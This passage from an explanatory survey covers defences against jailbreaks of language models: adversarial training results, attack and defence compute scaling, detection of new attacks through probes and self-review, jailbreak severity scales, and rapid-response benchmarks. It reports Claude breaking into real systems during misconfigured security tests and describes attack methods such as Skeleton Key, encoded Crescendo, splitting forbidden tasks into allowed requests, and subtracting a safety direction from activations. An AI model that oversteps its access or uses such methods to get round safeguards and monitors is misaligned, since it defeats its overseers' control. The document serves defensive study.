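| DAT (both) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The combination beats either part alone. On the same model, latent adversarial training left 94% of behaviours open to at least one attack, and the best earlier method left 77%. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT left 18%, while two earlier methods left 75% and 93%.

However, DAT had an advantage in this comparison. The attack that broke the earlier defences generates prompts with the same technique that produced DAT's training data, so only the other defences faced an attack they had not seen. PAIR is a fairer test of rephrasing, and the results there are less dramatic. DAT reduced PAIR's success from 13% to 8% on Llama, a difference of five behaviours, and from 14% to zero on Qwen. The five attacks in the main comparison did not include translating requests or putting them in the past tense, the two failures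 that motivated DAT.

The evidence that better coverage helps is more convincing. Raising the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. The effectiveness of the prompts also mattered. Training on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 candidates stopped 39% of these attacks, compared with 78% for the 16 most effective. Even one effective prompt per behaviour worked better than 16 ineffective ones. Both this training and ordinary embedding-space training reduced Llama's compliance with a set of harmless requests that sound harmful from 66% to 46%.

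Hu and colleagues also prove that the risk measured on diffusion prompts differs from the population risk by at most 2Mε. M is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how far the diffusion model's prompts differ from natural ones on average (0 means identical, 1 means no overlap). If M is 1 and ε is 0.1, for example, the two risks differ by at most 0.2. Nobody has measured ε for a real diffusion model, so the theorem gives a reason to want better generators but doesn't guarantee that the two risks are close in practice. Even a very small population risk would not rule out a few prompts that always work, and an attacker needs only one.

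Safety training on natural-language attacks can also make a model more vulnerable to optimised strings. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra training of this kind. With ten attempts, PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. A held-out test therefore needs both fluent rephrasings and optimised strings, since training against one may not protect a model against the other.

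### What ER-CAT's theorem proves

Alongside their method ER-CAT, Fu and Wang prove a result about generalisation from attacks on embeddings to attacks on the input itself. The proof concerns a much simpler task than chat. The model reads a list of examples, each pairing numbers x with a result y, and must then predict the result for a new x. The same hidden linear rule produces every y from its x. During training, the attacker may shift the embedding of every example by up to a set distance. In the test, the attacker shifts the last few examples directly, much as a jailbreak suffix changes the end of a prompt.

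Fu and Wang prove an upper limit on the model's average squared error under the worst such attack. The limit falls as the distance allowed in training grows, so training against larger changes to embeddings gives a better guarantee against changed inputs. They make several assumptions:

- The model has a single layer of attention, without the usual non-linear step.
- The numbers follow a normal distribution.
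- The weights start from a particular pattern with many zeros.
- Training reaches the exact minimum of a simplified loss that is never smaller than the true one.
- The embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs.

The limit also contains unspecified constants, and a falling upper limit does not guarantee that the error itself falls.

Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model also shows that, if the embedding matrix stays fixed, allowing a larger distance in training shrinks the model's predictions towards zero, whatever the question. Attackers can't change the answer of a model that always predicts zero, but such a model is as useless as a chatbot that refuses everything. The theorem makes it more plausible that protection carries over from embeddings to inputs. It does not address the distribution gap, because the attacker it assumes can only make limited changes to numbers and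 cannot rephrase anything.

### An attacker trained against the finished model

Activation consistency training (ACT) teaches a model to react to a disguised harmful request as it would to the plain one. It needs pairs of prompts, each made up of a plain request p and a jailbreak version p′ that works on the undefended model. A frozen copy of the original model reads p, while the model in training reads p′. Training then minimises

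E [ Σ ‖h(p′) − h₀(p)‖² ]

where h₀ and h are the activations of the frozen model and the one in training. E is the average over pairs, and the sum runs over every layer and over the tokens that both prompts share at the end. There are usually about six of these, and they contain only the formatting that ends the user's message and opens the model's answer. The researchers add the same loss for harmless requests without a disguise, so that the model keeps answering them normally.

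The method in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* acts just before the model starts to reason. This is useful because all five models in the paper write out their reasoning before they answer, and attackers can exploit that reasoning. Each model trained on only about 100 jailbreak pairs and 100 harmless requests.

For the adaptive test, the researchers trained a separate attacker, a language model with 7 billion weights, by reinforcement learning against every version of every model. Each attacker practised on its 15 harmful behaviours in about 1,800 attempts, and received the target's replies with a score for how harmful they were. In the test it had 40 attempts at each behaviour, and the attack counted as successful if at least one attempt worked. The table shows attack success rates with 95% intervals in brackets.

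| Model | Fixed jailbreaks, original | Adaptive attacker, original | Fixed jailbreaks, after ACT | Adaptive attacker, after ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% (52.8–71.5) | 100% (96–100) | 0% (0–3.8) | 0% (0–4) |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% (21.9–39.6) | 97% (91–99) | 1.0% (0.2–5.5) | 0% (0–4) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% (7.1–20.1) | 94% (87–97) | 4.5% (1.8–10.8) | 1% (0–6) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% (53.3–72.1) | 100% (96–100) | 2.4% (0.7–7.7) | 14% (8–22) |
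| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% (64.0–81.2) | 88% (84–92) | 11.2% (6.4–19.0) | 33% (29–37) |

The attacker beat every original model, so its failures against three of the hardened ones are some evidence that the training worked. The intervals for Gemma under the adaptive attacker look too narrow for a test on about 100 behaviours. On the 85 behaviours the attacker had not practised on, its success rate after ACT was 30%, with a more believable interval of 21% to 41%.

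The researchers also tried a rival method that trains the model to reproduce the entire reasoning and answer it would have given to the plain request. On Phi-4-reasoning, fixed jailbreaks never succeeded against this method, and they succeeded slightly more often against ACT. But the adaptive attacker still succeeded on 15% of behaviours with the rival method, more than with ACT, so anyone using only fixed tests would have ranked the two methods in the wrong order for that model.

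ACT did far worse against prompt injection. The researchers trained it on examples of injected text, then trained a new attacker to make the model begin its answer with a specified word. The attacker succeeded on 59% of examples against Qwen3-8B (interval 50–68%) and 63% against Qwen3-1.7B (54–72%). Fixed injections of the same kind had succeeded less than 1% of the time against both models. The attacker's lowest success rate was 37% (28–46%), against GPT-OSS-20B. Against Gemma-4-E4B, it succeeded at least 96% of the time, compared with 2% for fixed injections.

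Part of this difference may come from the attackers. The prompt-injection attacker made about 19,200 practice attempts, more than ten times as many as the jailbreak attacker, though it was a smaller model and had only eight attempts per example in the test. ACT may be better suited to jailbreaks, or the jailbreak attacker may have had too little practice. Repeating the jailbreak test with ten times the practice would help to separate these explanations. On GPT-OSS-20B, the jailbreak attacker did no better with 40 attempts than the fixed jailbreaks, which is another sign that the trained attackers were well short of the worst case.

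The results also cover only attackers who write prompts and read the replies. The researchers warn that someone with access to the model's gradients might get past ACT. They did test replacing the model's reasoning with reasoning that favoured compliance, and every hardened model still refused at least 98% of the time. But much of the protection in Qwen3-8B came from a single direction in its activations, and when the researchers subtracted a large enough multiple of it, the hardened model complied with most jailbreaks. Anyone who can run their own copy of the weights could do the same. ACT also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by about 3 to 8 percentage points.

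### How the costs of attack and defence grow

A test result applies only to the model and attack budget tested, and both models and budgets keep growing. Size alone does not reliably make a model more robust. Howe and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers of different sizes without adversarial training and attacked them with GCG. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model, with 7.6 million weights, and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion. On spam, however, one model had more than 50 times as many weights as another and was easier to attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also reports no consistent pattern in reward models. Of three sizes, the middle one, with 3 billion weights, was generally the most robust, and one type of attack worked better on larger models.

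The effect of model size is clearer with adversarial training. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but more compute overall because each round took more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed their data and found that, for spam classifiers with up to 2.6 billion weights, the compute needed to bring GCG's success rate to 10% or below grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of weights (95% interval for the exponent 0.42–0.78). A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much compute for adversarial training, though it needs only about 38% as many training examples. Because the compute used for the original training grew in proportion to N, adversarial training compute fell from about 0.3% of that amount for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

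The true exponent may be higher. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, and made the training attacks stronger more slowly for the small models. This probably inflated the compute figures for the small models. Canale also fitted the four smallest models, which shared a training schedule, but the interval for the exponent ran from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to show whether it is higher. These figures also describe a familiar attack, because GCG generated both the training and the test examples. When the team trained on random strings instead, no model got GCG's success rate down to 10%, so extra compute did not make up for a weak training attack.

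Attackers can also use more compute. Howe and colleagues compared the compute used for adversarial training with the compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every model size, so doubling the compute used for training less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a developer would have to use four times as much compute to double the amount the attacker needs. The slope was lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

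Larger models did shift the balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence might eventually take less compute than attack if the trend continues, though this is a long extrapolation from small classifiers. They also note that the defender's position might improve if training attacks were found by searching in embeddings or activations instead of with GCG, which takes a lot of compute.

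An attacker can also choose a method that needs less computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations needed to make a model comply with half of a set of harmful requests. Between Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion weights, the count rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for simple jailbreak templates. The 20-fold increase is mostly due to running a model about 15 times as large. Attackers can avoid much of this computation by searching for strings on a small open model and sending them to a larger one. Strings found on the 0.5-billion-weight model made Qwen3-8B comply with 15% of requests with ten attempts, and the success rate soon levelled off as the attacker used more computation.

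## How to notice and rank new attacks after release

A developer can respond only to attacks it knows about, and noticing an attack can take much longer than repairing the guard.

### Where developers learn of new attacks

Developers can find new attacks most directly in their own records of conversations. But having a comparably capable model check every conversation could double the cost of the service, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. At Google DeepMind, they built probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language-model reviewer. When a language model reviewed the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

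Probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. Suppose a probe scores each harmful token 4 and each harmless token −1, and flags an input when the average is above zero. A 100-token request with 50 harmful tokens averages 1.5, so the probe flags it. A 10,000-token document with the same 50 tokens averages about −0.98, so the probe misses it. Kramár and colleagues reduced the problem with probes that use the highest scores instead of the average, but their methods did little to stop adaptive attackers.

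Anthropic has Claude review its own conversations. After each response, the system adds a short instruction telling Claude to report whether the conversation looks harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, the method has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

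Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms. If a service handles a million conversations a day and 100 of them are high-priority misuse, the review would flag about 94 of those along with 10,000 harmless ones, so the urgency score matters as much as the flag. The percentages leave out any misuse that the stronger classifier missed too. If a jailbreak causes a model to treat a harmful request as harmless, the same model may repeat the mistake when it reviews the conversation.

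Developers can search old records again once they know what to look for, though the search may come months late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real systems during security tests, after a configuration mistake connected the tests to the internet. No outside attacker was involved, but the search had the same difficulties as a search for attacks. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It found the fourth in August, seven months after it happened, in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

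Investigators can also follow a group of attackers across many conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps and systems for monitoring dissidents. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared some of it with authorities and other companies. It chose the cases because they were notable or new, so readers can't use them to estimate how many operations went unnoticed.

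Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor learns of new categories of harm mainly from the companies that use its guard, such as a bank that saw requests for gambling help getting past it. A bank knows its own rules better than its supplier does, but it sees only its own traffic, and a user who gets a forbidden answer is unlikely to complain.

Red teams can be much faster. Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security. The institute jailbroke Claude Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and extended the jailbreak to longer agent tasks within days. Independent testers also compare companies' models. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models. It broke the safeguards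 of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Red teams mostly test existing rules, so they are unlikely to discover that a guard needs a rule about gambling. But they can find attacks that are hard to classify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes 74 hours of testing by a contractor, Trajectory Labs, which reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, without revealing the target or the goal. A reviewer who read any one of those requests would have found nothing wrong with it. Four of the ten led to a working exploit, each time with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help.

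Bug bounties pay outsiders to report the flaws they find. *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, from 0DIN's bounty programme for generative AI, describes testing each new model against every technique that has worked before. As the title indicates, the programme already had eleven jailbreaks when one made the news, but that count doesn't show how dangerous any of them were.

Sangfor's security staff also read preprints and security forums and write up each new technique with at least 30 examples. Unless the researchers warn the developer in advance, the developer learns of a published attack at the same time as everyone who might use it.

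Public reports can also be wrong. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, describes how Anthropic checked one researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous content. Without stored conversations, Anthropic could have checked the researcher's examples but not whether anyone else had used the technique.

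### Scoring how new a conversation is

Sangfor also searches its traffic automatically for harmful categories that nobody has named yet. An embedding model turns each conversation x into a list of numbers, φ(x). Unlike the token embeddings used in adversarial training, this list represents the whole conversation, and conversations with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The novelty score is the mean cosine distance to the ten nearest training samples:

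s(x) = (1/10) · Σ [ 1 − cos( φ(x), φ(x′) ) ]

The sum runs over the ten samples x′ in the guard's training data that are closest to x. The cosine is 1 when two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a familiar conversation scores close to zero.

The search has four steps:

1. Score every training sample against the rest of the training data, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores.
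2. Keep the live conversations that score above the threshold.
3. Group the kept conversations by similarity, and pass on any group with at least 30 members.
4. Have security staff decide whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise.

Suppose the threshold is 0.25. A question about card limits has cosines averaging 0.92 with its ten nearest neighbours, so it scores 0.08 and the program ignores it. A request for a betting system is nearest to questions about savings and transfers, with cosines averaging 0.6, so it scores 0.4 and the program keeps it. After each update, Sangfor recalculates the threshold with the new training data, so that a category the guard has learned no longer counts as new.

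The threshold is set so that about 1% of the training samples score above it. If live traffic resembled the training data, a bank with 100,000 conversations a day would get about 1,000 flags a day, nearly all of them for harmless conversations. The minimum group size removes most of these flags but delays detection. If three people a day ask for betting systems, the group takes ten days to reach 30. An attack that someone uses only a few times never reaches 30, however serious it is. A bank can probably accept these drawbacks for gambling advice, but the same rule would be a poor way to find one person seeking help with a weapon.

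Staff spend about two hours confirming a threat and preparing the examples for retraining. Ming and colleagues keep this step because an attacker could otherwise send misleading traffic to corrupt the guard's next training set.

### New forms and new content

Sangfor uses the novelty score to look for new content, such as a plainly worded request for a betting system. The score isn't meant to find new forms, such as classical Chinese used to request harms the guard already covers. Ming and colleagues consider jailbreak techniques too varied for reliable automatic detection, so people collect those.

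A detector that looks for odd wording may catch a new form, but new content can give it nothing to detect. Ming and colleagues tested this with AdaptiveGuard, an earlier system that retrains a guard when its detector flags an input as out-of-distribution. They measured the results with the F1 score:

F1 = 100 × 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of blocked inputs that are harmful, and R is the share of harmful inputs that the guard blocks. A perfect guard scores 100.

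| New threat | What is new | Did the detector fire? | AdaptiveGuard's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | Form | On part of the batch | 93.59 |
| Role-play | Form | On part of the batch | 94.49 |
| Mathematical symbols | Form | On part of the batch | 92.52 |
| Help with gambling | Content | On part of the batch | 86.35 |
| False claims about physical harm | Content | No | 70.05 |
| False claims about which country owns a territory | Content | No | 18.80 |

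If everything AdaptiveGuard blocked in the territorial test was harmful, a score of 18.80 means it caught about one harmful input in ten. The score of 70.05 is not much better than the 66.7 that a guard would get by blocking everything in a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs. Sangfor's own guard scored about 99 on both categories after training on them, so a guard could learn them once someone had noticed the gap.

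The gambling result shows that a detector can sometimes pick up new content. On the four threats where AdaptiveGuard's detector fired, it flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples, but the researchers trained AdaptiveGuard on the whole batch. Its scores on those threats therefore measure how well it learned from all the examples, and would probably have been lower if it had relied on its own detector to find them.

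The comparison does not show whether Sangfor's novelty score would have caught the two categories that AdaptiveGuard missed. One of the territorial examples is a question about hot pot that contains a false claim, and its embedding might well be close to those of harmless questions about food. Whether such a claim counts as harmful also depends on the law where the guard operates, which the developer cannot learn from embedding distances and has to be told.

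### Ranking attacks by severity

Once reports arrive, the developer has to decide which to handle first. In July 2026, after a dispute with the US government over a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies helping to develop it. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and scores each one on four axes.

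| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | It adds nothing | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the known technique into an attack | Long work by someone skilled at prompting | The model does most of the work |
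| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the four scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Among Anthropic's examples, a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while an attack on a database that appears in common tutorials gets CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

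Reviewers may raise the computed level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable jailbreak had revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no repair were likely soon, or if the jailbreak became more dangerous when combined with another. Without this option, the summed score could understate the danger in such cases, because low marks for breadth and ease would offset a very large capability gain.

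Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Today the gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw. A rating can therefore fall as other tools improve, or rise if a secret technique leaks, so a developer needs to review old ratings.

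Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, published two months later in September, still uses the scale's four axes and reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, calls the four criteria in Anthropic's draft scale a solid foundation but expects the scale to repeat the problems of the system it is based on, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS rates software flaws from 0 to 10 without considering whether anyone is exploiting them or what the affected machine does. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has stopped using it to set federal repair deadlines. Anthropic's draft also doesn't consider where the model is deployed, although the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Nor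 does any criterion record whether attackers are already using the jailbreak. A developer that keeps conversations could check this by searching them for the technique.

The newsletter also objects to companies rating jailbreaks of their own models, and favours a standard from an independent body such as OWASP, a software-security organisation that is developing a rival scale. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, but the concern is reasonable. The floor rule stops a company from lowering a level after calculating it, but the company can still give each axis a low score. Capability gain is the easiest axis to dispute, because it depends on which existing tools the company chooses for comparison.

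CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic's draft: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three overlap with Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, for a longer conversation or throughout a long agent task. CNAS also wants two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to receive reports, reproduce the attacks and test them on other companies' models. The ratings would then not depend on the developer's judgment alone, and the tests could reveal that a jailbreak reported for one model also works on others.

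### What a developer cannot see

A criminal with a working jailbreak has good reason not to report it and may need to send the developer's system very few requests. Some attacks developed on small models with public weights have worked directly on leading commercial systems, according to CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*. An attacker who works this way makes the failed attempts on a private machine, where the developer cannot see them. Refining a jailbreak against the live service produces many blocked requests, which give the developer a chance to notice the attack.

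Some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps none of their conversations. A guard can still check each request as it arrives, but the developer cannot connect requests from different days or search old conversations when it learns of a new attack. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a partial remedy that Anthropic began testing publicly in November 2026. The remedy helps these customers find misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

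A developer can also fail to monitor traffic it can access. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

When people run a model on their own hardware, its developer has no conversations to review. This also limits what other developers can see. If an attacker repeated the Trajectory Labs approach and ran the weaker model privately, Anthropic's records would contain only requests that its rules allow.

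## How to build a defence from a few observed attacks

A developer who finds a successful jailbreak needs to block the whole class of attacks it belongs to, because users can easily evade a block on the exact text by changing a few words. One example does not show how wide that class is. If a user got fraud advice by writing in classical Chinese, the guard's weakness could be classical Chinese in general, that kind of fraud, or only the combination of the two.

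### From one example to a thousand variants

Peng and colleagues deal with this by generating more examples. Their version of rapid response has six steps:

1. Observe a successful attack.
2. Have a language model summarise the strategy behind it.
3. Have the same model write new attacks that use this strategy for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy.
4. Add about as many harmless prompts.
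5. Adapt the defence to the combined data.
6. Reset the defence's threshold so that it blocks no more harmless prompts than before.

Proliferation consists of steps 2 and 3. Writing the summary first helps the model copy the attack's method while changing its topic. In the bank's case, the model would turn the fraud request into classical Chinese requests about forged documents, stolen passwords and so on. These requests share the archaic language but differ in topic, so a guard trained on them learns more about the disguise than about fraud. Automated red teaming instead looks for attacks unlike the known ones.

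Many of the variants are flawed. In one case, the generating model, Llama-3.1-70B, was supposed to write a disguised request for a bomb but instead wrote a request for a household device that warns people of emergencies. The training sets held about 1,000 variants per strategy, as many as the team had tried to generate, so they probably included most of the flawed ones. The method evidently works even when some harmless text is labelled as an attack.

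The choice of harmless prompts matters too. Peng and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, whose creators collected real conversations with ChatGPT and filtered out inappropriate content. One attack in their experiments hides a request in a half-finished table. If nearly every such table in the training data is an attack, the guard may learn to block people who want help with tables. In production, Ming and colleagues also put ordinary requests into each new disguise, so that the guard learns that the disguise alone is harmless.

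Step 6 makes the comparison between the old and new guards fair. Suppose the old guard blocked 20 of 1,000 harmless prompts. The developer scores the same prompts with the new guard and sets the threshold between the 20th and 21st highest scores. The new guard then also blocks 20, so if it stops more attacks, it must be better at separating attacks from harmless prompts.

When the defence is a guard, step 5 takes little computation. Peng and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each matrix of weights W unchanged and trains a small correction to it:

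W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the strength of the correction. The team used r = 8 and α = 32, and one pass through the data was enough. With r = 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix.

### Testing five defences on the same attacks

To measure how well this works, Peng and colleagues built RapidResponseBench from six published attack strategies. The benchmark gives each defence a few successful attacks of each kind, then tests it separately on new harmful requests that use the same strategies and on an unseen variant of each strategy.

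| Strategy | Attacks the defence learns from | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request until the target complies | Some words are also translated or misspelled |
| ReNeLLM | The request is part of a table or program to complete | The request is part of a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | The user tells the model to add a warning instead of refusing | The user also tells it to begin by agreeing |
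| Many-shot jailbreaking | Many examples of a model complying come before the request | There are more examples |
| Crescendo | The conversation moves gradually towards a forbidden topic | The user's messages are also encoded |
| Cipher | The request is in a simple code | The request is in a different code |

The training set and the two test sets each used 100 harmful requests, with no overlap between sets. The targets were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Llama Guard 2, a model with 8 billion weights, guarded each target by screening only the user's input. Another model then judged whether each attack had produced a harmful answer. The measure of false positives was how often each adapted system refused harmless WildChat prompts.

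The five defences all learned from the same observed attacks and their variants.

| Method | What it builds | Result on the two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Regex | Text patterns, written by a language model, that block any prompt they match | ASR fell more than 15-fold on the observed strategies, but the patterns worked much less well on unseen variants |
| Guard Fine-tuning | New weights for the guard | Best on both tests |
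| Embedding | A simple classifier that reads the prompt's embedding | Reduced ASR, but lost much of its effect on unseen variants |
| Guard Few-shot | A store from which the guard receives the five attacks most similar to each prompt | Reduced ASR and lost less of its effect on unseen variants |
| Defense Prompt | Suffixes that remind the model of its principles | Reduced ASR, sometimes more on unseen variants than on the observed strategies |

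The text patterns generalised poorly, probably because they depend on particular words. A pattern that matches the wording around a half-finished table misses the same request when it appears in a paragraph. A retrained guard can learn features that do not depend on specific wording.

With one observed example of each strategy, Guard Fine-tuning cut the average attack success rate (ASR) by 99.6% on the observed strategies and by 93.6% on unseen variants. The difference matters when an attacker keeps trying. If an attack originally worked half the time, these reductions would lower its success rate to 0.2% for an observed strategy and 3.2% for an unseen variant. Over 20 independent attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success would be about 4% with the observed strategy and 48% with the unseen variant.

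Most of the benefit came from having many variants. Guard Fine-tuning left an average ASR of 12% across the two tests without variants, and about 1.3% with the full 1,000 attempts per strategy. In the run without variants, the team repeated the observed attacks until the data set was just as large, so the improvement came from variety, not longer training. A stronger generating model helped less. Going from the weakest model (8 billion weights) to the strongest (405 billion) lowered the ASR by about 40%, and some steps up in ability raised it. Without variants, Defense Prompt beat both Guard Fine-tuning and Regex, so a suffix might be a useful stopgap while a developer generates data.

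The guard's refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, but this test was easy because its harmless prompts came from WildChat, as did those in the training data. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that part of the good result may come from the guard adjusting to that collection. The test is weak evidence of how the guard would treat a user who wants help with a table, unless WildChat contains many such requests.

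### What success on variants leaves open

An observed attack applies one strategy to one harmful request, and proliferation generates attacks that apply the same strategy to other requests. RapidResponseBench tests the defence on the same strategies with other requests, and then on slightly altered versions of those strategies. Every attack in both tests uses a strategy already represented among the observed attacks, so the 93.6% figure does not show how well the defence would work against a new strategy. A developer could measure this by training on five of the strategies and testing on the sixth.

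Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of this kind in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, using examples in the model's prompt. Skeleton Key succeeded 53% of the time against three undefended models, 41% when the prompt contained refusals of plain harmful requests, and 43% when it contained refusals of ReNeLLM attacks. The ReNeLLM examples therefore protected against Skeleton Key no better than the plain harmful requests did.

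Existing guards also do much worse on unfamiliar attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that the researchers wrote. Every guard did worse on the new prompts, and Qwen3Guard-8B, which did best on the public ones, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Guards may have trained on some of the public prompts, so part of the drop could come from memorisation. Either way, the public score would badly mislead a developer who expected new attacks.

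One possible answer is to generate new strategies as well as new variants. In *DARWIN* (2026), an attack generator keeps evolving, and a guard keeps training on the attacks it produces. The guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks, more than any other guard in the comparison, though this figure does not account for false positives. This approach brings rapid response closer to ordinary adversarial training and has the same weakness, because the guard learns only from the strategies that the generator can find.

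The experiment's age also matters, because all three target models date from 2024 or earlier and some newer models already resist well-known attacks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe responses from 11% to 19%, but Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the same kinds of request without them. A developer today is more likely to be responding to a less familiar attack that got past such a model, and one example of that attack may be harder to generalise from than one example of Skeleton Key.

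Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, even if checking it beforehand would have been too slow. Their simulation uses the same judge to find the attacks and to decide which ones count, whereas a real developer first has to notice the attack.

Even if detection works, the first successful attack has already done its harm. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid response a better fit for harms that build up over many requests, such as a fraud campaign, than for harms that need only one answer. They add that it works better if people try a new jailbreak on something mild, such as getting the model to swear, before they use it for something dangerous, because the mild use gives the developer a warning.

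Finally, no attacker in the benchmark responds to the new defence. The researchers chose the unseen variants to imitate changes an attacker might make, but they did not search the retrained guard for weaknesses and leave that test to later work.

### Storing attacks with refusals

Later systems mostly avoid changing any weights. Chen and colleagues argue against repeated fine-tuning because it is expensive, can make a model forget earlier training, and must be done separately for each model. These are good reasons not to keep retraining a large chatbot, but they apply less well to Guard Fine-tuning, which trains only a small part of a small guard that can protect several chatbots.

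Safety Context Retrieval (SCR) keeps a pool of harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. The pool begins with 50,000 plain harmful requests. The developer adds about 100 examples of each new attack it identifies, and another model writes the refusals. When a user sends a request, an embedding model finds the most similar entries in the pool, and the system puts them in the chatbot's prompt as examples of what to refuse. Guard Few-shot works similarly but gives the examples to the guard.

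With 8 to 16 examples of ReNeLLM or Skeleton Key in the pool, the search nearly always retrieved examples of the correct attack, even among 50,000 other entries. Getting the chatbot to act on these examples was harder than retrieving them. The table gives attack success rates with four retrieved examples for two of the strategies in RapidResponseBench.

| Model | Skeleton Key, no defence | Skeleton Key, SCR | ReNeLLM, no defence | ReNeLLM, SCR |
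|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% | 10.2% | 39.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.9% | 32.6% | 61.0% | 15.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3% | 18.4% | 75.0% | 14.0% |
| Average | 53.4% | 20.4% | 58.3% | 9.7% |

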